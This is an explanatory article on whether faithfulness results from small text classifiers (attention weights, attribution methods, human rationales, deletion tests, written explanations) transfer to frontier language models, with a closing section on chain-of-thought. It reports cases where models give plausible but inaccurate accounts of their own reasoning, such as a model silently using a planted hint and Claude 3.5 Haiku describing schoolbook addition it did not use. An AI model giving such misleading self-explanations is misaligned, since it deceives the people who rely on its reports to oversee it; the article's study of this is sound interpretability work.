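# Do faithfulness findings from small classifiers carry over to frontier language models?

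## What faithfulness means, and how a small classifier differs from a frontier model

In machine learning, faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced a model's output. Nobody can follow by eye the millions or billions of arithmetic steps inside a language model, so people who use one to sort medical records or assess loan applications depend on some summary of why it gave its answer, such as a highlighted phrase, a set of scores, or a paragraph of reasons. That summary can misreport how the model reached its answer even if everything it says about the record or application is true.

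Researchers learned most of what they know about faithfulness from small classifiers. These models have roughly 20 to 350 million parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) and choose one label for a text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The systems people now consult are far larger, write long passages of reasoning and carry out tasks over many steps. The most capable of them at any given time are called frontier models. Whether the older findings hold for frontier models depends partly on what "faithful" means, since the word has acquired more than one meaning.

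### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual definitions come from Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 opinion piece, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. It defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people.

In one of Jacovi and Goldberg's cases, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. To fill in the case, suppose the prediction rests almost entirely on the defendant's postcode. If the explanation cites three earlier convictions instead, the judge will find it plausible, but it is unfaithful because the model barely used them. An explanation that cites the postcode is faithful, though the judge may well dismiss it as a malfunction. Jacovi and Goldberg think the plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome,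 since the judge will act on it.

Asking people whether an explanation looks good therefore cannot measure faithfulness, and neither can watching whether it helps them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better at their task, because a nicer-looking highlight would signal a correct answer, even though every highlight would misstate what the model relied on. They also advise evaluators not to use the correct labels when judging faithfulness, because an explanation of a wrong answer can be just as faithful as one of a right answer.

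They also recommended no longer treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read simplifies the model, so a determined critic can always find an input where the explanation doesn't match the model's behavior. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. How well findings from classifiers carry over to frontier models is therefore also a matter of degree.

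### Kinds of explanation

Attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024) sorts the common techniques into three groups. Gradient methods compute how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers representing each word. Attention methods use the weights the network applies when it combines information from different words. Perturbation methods alter or delete words, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. LIME is a perturbation method that does this repeatedly for a single text, fits a simple model to the results and uses that model's weights as the scores.

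An extracted rationale is a passage of the input offered as the reason for the model's decision. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven datasets, including film reviews and reports of medical trials, in which human annotators marked the passages that support the correct label. Overlap between a model's rationale and the annotators' marks measures plausibility, but it doesn't show whether the model used those passages.

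Generative models, which write text, can also explain their own answers when asked. These self-explanations do not have to be prose. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested models on naming the important words, redacting them, and rewriting the text so that the answer would change. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, advise caution about all self-explanations because a model generates them by the same process as its answers, without access to any information about how that process ran. Training for coherent and helpful replies also makes the explanations persuasive.

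Chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a school exercise about finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose legs measure 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras's theorem, gets 13 cm, adds the three lengths and answers 30 cm. It takes a test to find out whether these lines record how the model reached 30, though readers naturally assume they do.

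### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For extracted rationales, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures that later work adopted widely. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model $m$ assigns to its predicted label $j$ for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text with the rationale removed. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the important parts go. Sufficiency is the drop when only the important parts stay. A faithful rationale should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency, which confuses many readers at first, since a low "sufficiency" means that the rationale suffices.

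Suppose a classifier labels a film review positive with probability 0.92, and an explanation picks out the single word "superb". Removing "superb" lowers the probability to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57. Keeping only "superb" gives a probability of 0.88, so sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04. The high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency both support the explanation. If it had picked out "film" instead, the probability might have been 0.91 without the word and 0.55 with only that word. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.01 and sufficiency 0.37, and the explanation would fail on both measures. Comprehensiveness can also be negative, which means the probability rose when the word was removed.

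Attribution scores rank every word but don't select any, so researchers must choose a cut-off. ERASER's simplest solution is to keep as many top-scoring words as human annotators mark on average for that dataset. ERASER also averages the two measures over several cut-offs, from the top 1 percent of words to the top 50 percent, so that the result depends less on one arbitrary threshold.

Tests of this kind, which remove or mask input and measure the change in output, are deletion tests. They rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg report this assumption without endorsing it, and the film review shows how it can fail. If the reviewer had also written "a masterpiece", deleting "superb" alone might leave the probability at 0.90. Comprehensiveness would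 then be 0.02, even though both phrases supported the same label. Deleting words may also create an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's output on it may be poor evidence of how it handled the intact review.

### Causal and explanatory faithfulness

Unlike highlighted words, written reasoning can itself affect the model's answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, found that the literature was using "faithfulness" for two properties: whether the text describes the decision correctly (explanatory faithfulness) and whether the answer depends on the reasoning the model wrote (causal faithfulness).

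Whether an explanation can be causally faithful depends on when the model writes it. If the model answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation cannot have influenced the answer. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) points out that it can still be an accurate description. If the reasoning comes first, causal faithfulness is possible but not guaranteed. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) stress that reasoning written before an answer did not necessarily cause it, because the answer may already be inevitable when the first sentence of reasoning appears.

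To test explanatory faithfulness, researchers change the input and check whether the explanation reflects the change. In one example from the 2024 paper, a model judges whether a text about three people in a carriage drawn by four horses contradicts the statement that the horses are scrawny. It gives "contradiction" a probability of 23.6 percent. Inserting the word "joyous" before "horses" raises this to 94.4 percent, and the new explanation mentions the added word, stating that the horses are joyous and so not scrawny. To test causal faithfulness, researchers keep the question the same and edit the reasoning, for instance by cutting it short or adding a mistake, and check whether the answer changes.

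The triangle example shows that reasoning can have one of these properties and lack another. A model might settle on 30 cm before it writes a word, because its internal computation has already applied Pythagoras's theorem and added the sides. If it then writes out those same steps, the reasoning describes the computation correctly but fails the causal test, because editing the steps would not change the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a variant in which the prompt contains a false hint, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy 32 into its last step and answer 32 cm without mentioning the hint. The answer may well depend on the line that contains 32, but a reader would attribute the error to bad addition when it came from the hint.

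Siegel and colleagues give two reasons for measuring the properties separately. First, more capable models can solve more tasks without writing anything down, so their answers may depend less on the written text for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Second, text that determines the answer isn't necessarily informative, because a model could come to use words differently from people and so mislead readers.

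Not everyone accepts the split. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* requires that each step be relevant to the conclusion, that the conclusion depend on the steps, and that the text disclose every critical cause. The paper also includes soundness, meaning correct reasoning by normal standards, but applies it loosely because a model can reason badly and report it accurately. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires influence to pass from the prompt through the CoT to the answer, with no shortcut from prompt to answer. By that standard, the model that had 30 cm from the start is unfaithful, even if its account is accurate. Two experiments on the same model can therefore reach opposite verdicts and both be correct, so a comparison across model sizes means little unless we know which property each experiment measured.

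### One decision and many

The typical small classifier is BERT. *BERT* (2018) describes two versions, with 110 million and 340 million parameters, and engineers train a separate copy for each task. A copy trained on film reviews, for example, takes a text of at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each label in a single pass. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write this setting as $y = f(x)$. Because there is one input and one decision, the obvious quantity to measure in a deletion test is the change in the chosen label's probability.

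A generative model produces its output one token at a time. In the notation of Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, it draws token $x_t$ from

$$P(x_t \mid \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{Y}_{<t}; \theta)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the prompt, $\mathcal{Y}_{<t}$ is everything the model has written so far and $\theta$ stands for its parameters. Each step is therefore a classification in its own right, with the whole vocabulary as the set of labels, and any attribution method built for classifiers can score it. In that narrow sense the old tools transfer without modification.

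Walker and Ewetz criticise methods that score each output token against the prompt and discard the influence of the text in between. This is a problem when explaining an answer as a whole. In the triangle example, suppose the scores sum to one at each step. When the model writes "30", a score of 0.6 goes to the "13" it wrote earlier, and 0.2 each to "5" and "12" in the prompt. When it wrote "13", a score of 0.4 went to the word "right" in "right triangle", and 0.3 each to "5" and "12". If we count only direct influence, "right" contributed nothing to the answer. Following the path through "13" gives it 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Without that word, the model would have had no reason to use Pythagoras's theorem, so the direct method misses something essential even in a six-line solution.

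A six-line chain of reasoning is now short. The chains that Lanham and colleagues studied in 2023, from a 175-billion-parameter model, averaged four sentences. Frontier models write thousands of tokens of reasoning and then act, by running a program or sending a query, and the result becomes input to the next step. An explanation may therefore have to cover a whole trajectory of actions and observations.

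Small classifiers are also easier to access. Anyone can download BERT and compute its gradients. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) observes that gradient methods are nearly impossible to apply to large models because of their size and because many are proprietary, which pushes researchers towards tests that need only inputs and outputs. Much of the evidence therefore comes from an intermediate group, open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. For example, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such models on film reviews and sentence pairs from ERASER. Keeping the classifier's task while changing the model allows a clean comparison with the older work, but choosing between two labels is a poor substitute for long reasoning.

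### Two questions and four views

Whether the findings carry over involves two questions. The first is whether they replicate, meaning that repeating the old test on a large generative model gives the same result. The second is whether the test still measures faithfulness there, which Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt. They argue that large models violate the linearity assumption and two others that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, namely that models making the same predictions reason in the same way, and that similar inputs with similar outputs reflect similar reasoning. Identical prompts can yield different answers from one run to the next, and a stray comma can change a prediction.

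Suppose a large model rates the film review positive at 0.92, and at 0.90 after "superb" is removed. The word may not have mattered, or the model may know the film from its training data and have relied on that knowledge only once the word was gone. Both explanations fit the same small drop. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* by training their model on text with masked positions, so that a missing word is a familiar input. Most large models were not trained this way, so replicating a finding on them does not show that the measurement is valid.

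Researchers hold four competing views on whether the findings carry over. The first, represented by Barez and colleagues, is that they do, and that the written reasoning of large models is often as plausible and as unfaithful as earlier explanations were. The second is that larger models give more faithful explanations, as Kalyvas and colleagues found within their two model families and Siegel and colleagues (2025) found across 75 models. The third is that larger models depend less on the reasoning they write, and Lanham and colleagues supplied the early evidence for this. The fourth, held by Chaduvula and colleagues, is that attributing a single prediction to its input is the wrong kind of explanation for long tasks, which need an account of the whole run.

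These views conflict less than they seem to, because the evidence for the second concerns explanatory faithfulness and the evidence for the third concerns causal faithfulness. A model could get better at describing its decisions while its answers depend less on what it wrote beforehand. It is also unclear up to what model size the second view holds. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations help predict what a model will do, and that this benefit grows steadily with size in one open family but shows no clear trend among proprietary models.

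## What studies of small classifiers found

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers working with small text classifiers made five findings about faithfulness. The four views disagree about whether these findings hold for frontier models. The evidence comes from BERT and its relatives and from older designs, chiefly the LSTM, a recurrent network that processes text word by word while keeping a running memory. Some of the arguments would apply to a model of any size, while others depend on how particular small models behaved.

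### Attention weights

An LSTM classifier with attention turns each word $t$ of a text into a list of numbers $h_t$, its hidden state, and assigns it a weight $\alpha_t$. The weights sum to one, and the model predicts from the weighted average

$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

An attention weight seems to measure how much a word mattered, and many researchers highlighted words in the text according to their weights. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this interpretation in *Attention is not Explanation* on ten datasets, from film reviews to hospital discharge notes.

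"Attention is not Explanation" first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, gradients and the change in output when the word is left out. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 on IMDB film reviews, while on posts about baseball and hockey it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

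Jain and Wallace then tested whether different attention weights would have changed the model's prediction. In one negative review, the model put a large weight on "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". Keeping the rest of the model fixed, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals and found a set that emphasised "was" instead. The model's score stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative. Randomly shuffling the weights for that review changed the score by a median of only 0.006. The search succeeded on many texts in every dataset, but was less successful on the notes of diabetic patients, probably because a few words determine the prediction there.

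Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and built a new set for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. The average IMDB review also has 179 tokens, and countless sets of weights can give the same average of 179 numbers, so the existence of alternatives doesn't make the actual weights meaningless.

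Their own experiments partly supported each side. When they made all the attention weights equal, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles. The predictions for the news articles barely needed attention, so attention can hardly explain them. The researchers also transferred the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes notes, this network scored 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights, so the LSTM's weights did carry information about which words matter.

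Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention. One model scored 0.906 on IMDB, against 0.902 for the original, with substantially different weights. These adversarial weights were usually poor guides for the simpler network, but Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that their existence should worry anyone looking for the one true explanation of a prediction. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments. Those experiments make attention doubtful as an explanation, but not useless.

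The models' small size does not seem to cause the problem. Jain and Wallace suspected that the cause is mixing. Each hidden state can contain information from every other word, so a weight on "waste" is a weight on a blend of words. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that handles words separately, the average τ between attention weights and gradients on IMDB rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Large language models mix words at every layer, so the objection should apply to them at least as strongly. The experiment is harder to repeat on these models because they apply attention many times and have no single set of attention weights to replace.

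### Disagreement between attribution methods

According to *Order in the Court* (2021), Bastings and Filippova asked why researchers worried about attention when other methods already existed for scoring the importance of words. But those methods contradict one another. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film-review sentence that BERT classified. One gradient method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, while LIME and another gradient method gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected the model of relying on actors' names could not tell from these scores whether it did.

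In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared nine variants of explainability methods on three kinds of model: an LSTM, a convolutional network (which detects short patterns of words) and a BERT with 110 million parameters. The data were film reviews, tweets, and sentence pairs from the e-SNLI dataset, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They scored each method on five properties, including faithfulness and agreement with human annotators, and averaged the results on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME had the highest average for BERT on the sentence pairs (0.809) but the lowest for the LSTM on film reviews (0.233), below the 0.343 for random scores.

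Gradient methods did best overall, but only with the right way of turning a gradient into a score for each word. The model represents a word as hundreds of numbers, and the gradient has a component for each, so the method must combine these components into one score. For one gradient method applied to BERT on the sentence pairs, taking the length of the gradient vector (its L2 norm) gave an average of 0.796, while taking the mean of its components gave 0.364.

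The results for faithfulness alone were less encouraging. Atanasova and colleagues masked words in order of importance, 10 percent at a time, and measured how quickly the model's performance fell. A lower score means a faster fall, and so a more faithful method. For BERT on the sentence pairs, the best method scored 37 and random ordering scored 56. On the much longer film reviews, only one of the nine methods beat random ordering. It scored 49.05 against 49.26, a far smaller difference than the variation between training runs.

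None of this shows which method is right, because nobody knows which words BERT used. Bastings and colleagues therefore created examples in which they knew which tokens determined the label. They inserted tokens that did not occur in the original data into copies of real texts and set the labels to match. In the simplest version, one token always meant "negative" and another always meant "positive". In harder versions, a token counted only if a second one was also present, or the order of two tokens decided the label. Adding these examples made each dataset 20 percent larger.

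They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained one, BERT averaged 99.9 percent accuracy, while a BERT trained only on the original data scored 50 percent, which is chance. The planted tokens must therefore have driven the predictions, so a faithful method should rank them at the top.

With BERT, planted tokens made up a share of at least 0.99 of the L2 gradient method's top-ranked words on seven of nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, and never less than 0.87. With the LSTM, the share was only about 0.5 on six of the nine. Multiplying the gradient by the input worked better on the LSTM, where it found all the single-token shortcuts, than on BERT, where it scored between 0.29 and 0.59. But its LSTM score dropped to 0.35 on IMDB when the shortcut required two tokens. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gaps are large.

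For BERT and simple shortcuts, one method did work, so this result is more hopeful than "the methods disagree" suggests. But the choice of method doesn't carry over. Bastings and colleagues warn that models of another size or depth may give different results. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that attribution may work less well on large, complex networks, since most methods got their best faithfulness scores on the convolutional network. However, their three models differ in design as well as size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

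Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, met the same difficulty when moving from one scale to another. They trained tiny networks to recognise strings that obey a known grammar, which let them check whether methods for detecting interactions between symbols recovered the rules. A method's success there was a poor guide to its performance on a larger language model judging English sentences, which they call the attribution generalisation problem. A ranking of methods holds only for the models and tasks on which someone tested it, whatever the models' size, so the advice to use L2 gradients probably needs a new test when the scale changes.

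### Agreement with human rationales

Planted shortcuts require training a new model, so many researchers instead judged methods by whether they highlighted the words human annotators had marked. The ERASER results of DeYoung and colleagues show why this is unsafe. They trained classifiers that combined BERT with an LSTM, then scored the words of each text by attention, gradients, LIME and random numbers. For each combination, the table gives agreement with the annotators (the area under a precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 when every marked word ranks above every unmarked one) and comprehensiveness. Higher is better for both.

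| Word scores from | Film reviews | Reading comprehension | e-SNLI sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 / 0.129 | 0.244 / 0.036 | 0.395 / 0.105 |
| Gradients | 0.385 / 0.142 | 0.224 / 0.077 | 0.416 / 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.280 / 0.187 | 0.208 / 0.213 | 0.513 / 0.437 |
| Random | 0.259 / 0.058 | 0.186 / 0.029 | 0.357 / 0.081 |

On film reviews, the two measures rank the three methods in opposite orders. Attention highlights the words a person would choose, but removing them affects the prediction less than removing the words LIME chooses. The same reversal occurs in reading comprehension. On the sentence pairs, however, LIME scores highest on both measures. A method can therefore be both plausible and faithful, but you can't infer one from the other.

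DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that their measures were the best available, and ERASER also contains evidence that does not rely on deletion. Some of its models have one part that extracts words from the text and another that predicts the label from those words alone, so the extracted words are certain to be what the second part used. DeYoung and colleagues trained one version of such a model with the annotators' marks and another without. On the sentence pairs, the two versions predicted almost equally well, with F1 scores of 0.917 and 0.903, but the words they extracted overlapped with the human rationales to very different degrees, at 0.692 and 0.379. A model can therefore predict accurately from words that people would not have picked.

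Overlap with human marks measures only plausibility, whatever the model's size. How often plausibility and faithfulness differ may well change with size, since a more capable model might rely on the same evidence as a careful reader, but showing this would still require a separate test of faithfulness.

### Fragile attributions and fragile tests

Several researchers then questioned whether attributions were stable enough to interpret. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested BERT, a variant called RoBERTa and smaller "distilled" copies of both on four datasets that included financial headlines and short biographies. They trained each classifier twice from the same pretrained network and data, changing only the random starting values of the layers added on top. The two versions of each classifier made the same prediction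 on the vast majority of texts.

For texts on which the twins agreed, Zafar and colleagues took each twin's top quarter of words and divided the number of shared words by the number that appeared in either list, so identical lists would score 100 percent. Across the sixteen combinations of model and dataset, the average score was 68 percent for simple gradients and 56 percent for integrated gradients, a more elaborate method. For a text of 40 words, 56 percent means that about seven of the top ten words match. That is a fair amount of overlap, but a loan applicant could still get different reasons depending on which twin the bank used.

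They also compared each trained classifier with one whose added layers were untrained. Simple gradients matched 69 percent of the time, slightly more than between the twins. KernelSHAP, a perturbation method, gave more sensible results, matching 65 percent of the time between twins and 29 percent between trained and untrained models. Attribution methods beat random scores in a deletion test even on the untrained classifiers, so beating random scores is weak evidence that a method reveals anything about what the classifier learned.

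The "untrained" models kept BERT's pretrained network, which already encodes much about language, so some overlap is expected. Two models that agree on a label may also have reached it in different ways, so different attributions could both be faithful. Zafar and colleagues instead assume that models with identical predictions should have identical attributions, which is close to one of the assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. Zafar and colleagues also suggest that the text itself can cause attributions to differ, because a review that praises a film five times contains several sets of words that would each justify the label.

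*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) questions what it means when a model's confidence falls in a deletion test. Earlier critics had already objected that deleting words creates out-of-distribution inputs, usually arguing that confidence might fall because the input is strange and not because information was lost. Hase and colleagues found this argument too weak, because for a given trained model, replacing the words undoubtedly caused the fall.

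Suppose engineers train BERT on single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explain its classification of "superb" by replacing the word with a mask symbol. The importance of "superb" is the prediction for "superb" minus the prediction for the mask. Since the mask never occurred in the sentiment data, the model didn't learn from that data how to classify it. The prediction for the mask, and therefore part of the importance score, depends largely on random starting values and the engineers' design choices. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned" because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned.

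One group of researchers proposed adding to the training data a copy of every text with most of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets but made the models much more robust to missing words. Using models trained this way, they compared each explanation method with a random search for the words that scored best on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, giving each the same computing budget. Of the methods tested, which included LIME and integrated gradients, only their own search method consistently beat random search.

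Even on ordinary classifiers, a deletion score can mislead researchers comparing models. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) masked words in order of importance until the label changed. The fewer words they had to mask, the higher the fidelity score. On Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless, BERT and RoBERTa classified about equally well, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7, but their fidelity scores were 30.4 and 11.8.

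RoBERTa scored low because its label never changed on 86 percent of the comments, however many words were deleted, compared with 9 percent for BERT. Over 90 percent of the comments were harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. RoBERTa's low score may therefore reflect good judgment rather than bad explanations. In another example, a classifier rated the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" 99 percent positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the rating to 72 percent, but masking everything except "words" brought it back to 95 percent.

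Crothers and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations moved further from those of ordinary texts as more of the text was masked. They conclude that masking scores can be used to compare explanation methods on one model, but not to show that one model is more interpretable than another. This matters for any claim that faithfulness rises or falls with model size, because testing it requires comparing models.

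Whether these problems persist depends more on a model's training than on its size. Hase and colleagues removed much of the difficulty without changing model size, and later researchers have tried weakening a word's representation instead of deleting the word entirely. A frontier model's training data includes plenty of damaged text, which might help, but the model can also fill gaps from memory. The warning against comparing models applies at any size.

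### Words missing from written explanations

The remaining finding concerns explanations written as sentences. These can contain words that aren't in the input, so scores for input words don't apply to them. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced the insertion test from the horse-drawn carriage example. They trained T5-base, a text-generating model of roughly BERT's size, to give a label and an explanation for each input. A second T5-base then proposed words to insert. If an insertion changed the label and the new explanation contained none of the inserted words, they counted the explanation as unfaithful.

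In one case, the model compared a description of a man in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit". Its label was that the description neither supported nor contradicted the sentence, and its explanation was that not all men are tall. When the sentence became "A tall person in a blue suit", the label changed to "contradiction", but the explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention blue.

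This test avoids the usual obstacle, noted in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), that nobody knows the reasoning behind a prediction. It requires knowing only that the inserted word changed the prediction. Atanasova and colleagues ran it on e-SNLI and two datasets of common-sense questions, using insertions from the second T5 as well as random adjectives and adverbs. For the e-SNLI model with the most failures, some insertion changed the label on 67 percent of the test items, and the explanation left out the inserted word for 55 percent of those, or 37 percent of all items. The highest overall failure rates on the other two datasets were 59 and 52 percent.

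Atanasova and colleagues stress that these percentages are not overall rates of unfaithfulness. Trying more insertions would find more failures. An inserted word might also affect the prediction indirectly, by making the model rely on another part of the sentence that the explanation does mention. But a manual check of 800 items found no explanation that paraphrased the inserted word, so the strict word matching did not inflate the percentages.

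A second test in the same paper turns the reasons in an explanation into a new input and checks whether the model still gives the same label. On one of the common-sense datasets, 23 to 40 percent of explanations failed. The researchers also varied whether one model or two produced the label and the explanation, and whether the explanation depended on the label. No arrangement was consistently more faithful than the others.

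This finding is the most likely of the five to depend on the models being small. T5-base learned to explain by imitating human examples, and in e-SNLI 97 percent of the training explanations fit a short list of templates, such as "X is the same as Y". A model that fills in templates may omit "blue" because it lacks the skill to write a better sentence. A frontier model can explain itself without such training and can easily include an extra adjective. The same test can be applied to any model that writes explanations, but the failure rates found in small models may not hold for frontier models.

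### The five findings

1. Attention weights are doubtful explanations, because very different weights can give almost the same prediction.
2. Attribution methods disagree with one another, and the best method changes with the model and the task.
3. Agreement between a rationale and human annotators does not show that the rationale is faithful.
4. Attributions and deletion tests are fragile. Models that make the same predictions can receive different attributions, and deletion scores depend on how a model responds to unfamiliar text.
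5. Written explanations often omit words that changed the prediction.

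## The view that the findings carry over

People who think the older findings carry over start from the point that an explanation can read well and still misreport a model's decision, whatever the model's size. Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions don't refer to size. Anyone who claims that a large model explains itself faithfully therefore needs evidence beyond well-written text. This argument places the burden of proof on them, but it doesn't show how often large models' explanations are wrong. Proofs about attribution methods and experiments on larger models provide more evidence about that.

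### Limits on attribution methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on methods that have two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input $x$ and its average output over some reference inputs, called the baseline $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \Phi(f,\mu,x)_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X)$$

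Here $\Phi(f,\mu,x)_j$ is the score that the method gives feature $j$ of model $f$. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over combinations of the other features. Many people trust these methods more because of these guarantees.

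Suppose a loan model uses only income, in thousands of dollars, and the baseline is an income of 0. The model gives an approval probability of 0.2 at the baseline and 0.6 at an income of 50, so a complete method must give income a score of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. In one version of the model, the probability rises from 0.55 at an income of 45 to 0.65 at 55. In another, it falls from 0.65 to 0.55 over the same range. Income scores 0.4 in both versions because both give 0.6 at 50, but a small raise would help the applicant in the first and hurt them in the second. Linearity extends this construction to models with many features.

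Bilodeau and colleagues treat the applicant's question as a test between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near $x$. Specificity is the worst-case probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. For any decision rule that uses only the attribution,

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

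A coin toss gives 0.5 for each and already reaches this limit, so no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof makes two main assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range the user is asking about, and the class of possible models must include functions built from a few straight pieces, like the two loan models. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition, and larger ones do too, since they can represent even more functions.

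However, the theorem is about the worst model in the class, which training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets of tables and images, but did not test text. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on the tables, but every method was close to chance on the images.

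Plain gradients still reliably show whether the output responds to a small enough change, and rerunning a model on altered inputs shows how the output changes, which is roughly what a deletion test does. If the baseline is a mask symbol and the question is what happens when that mask replaces a word, the baseline lies inside the range of interest, so the proof doesn't apply. But the theorem is a reason not to read a positive score for "good" as a sign that a stronger word would raise a review's rating.

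*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar weakness for features inside a language model. The researchers scored 116 internal features and strengthened or weakened them to see how the output changed. In the linear version of the experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients correlated at 0.26 with a feature's importance but at −0.05 with the direction of its effect. The weights of a simple linear probe predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

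Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a different limit and checked the proof by computer. When features are correlated, no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and order every feature without ties. For example, one training run may produce a loan model that relies mostly on income, and the next an equally accurate one that relies on the ratio of debt to income. A ranking that reflects each model must change between runs, while a stable ranking must either tie the two features or be wrong about one of the models. This helps explain why Zafar and colleagues found different attributions for classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. The result matters less to users of a frontier model, who usually want to understand the one version they are using.

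*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* raises a dilemma for attribution in general. Gradient methods measure how a model responds to tiny changes in its input, but people want to know what happens if a whole word changes. Perturbation methods change whole words, but they produce out-of-distribution inputs. Making the model larger solves neither problem, though training it on masked text can address the problem of out-of-distribution inputs.

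### Written reasoning as an explanation

These results are about attribution scores, so they don't cover written reasoning. Barez and colleagues argue that a CoT is not in itself an explanation. They attribute this to the transformer, the network design shared by BERT and most large language models. A transformer processes many aspects of a problem in parallel, while a CoT is a single sequence of steps. To divide 24 by 3, a model may simultaneously recall the answer, recognise 24 from the 8 times table and compute the quotient. If it then writes out a long division, the text describes at most one of these routes.

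They also cite research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition features with something like a lookup table for sums of "something near 36" and "something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model gave the method children learn at school, adding the digits and carrying the one. This explanation was plausible but left out the lookup table.

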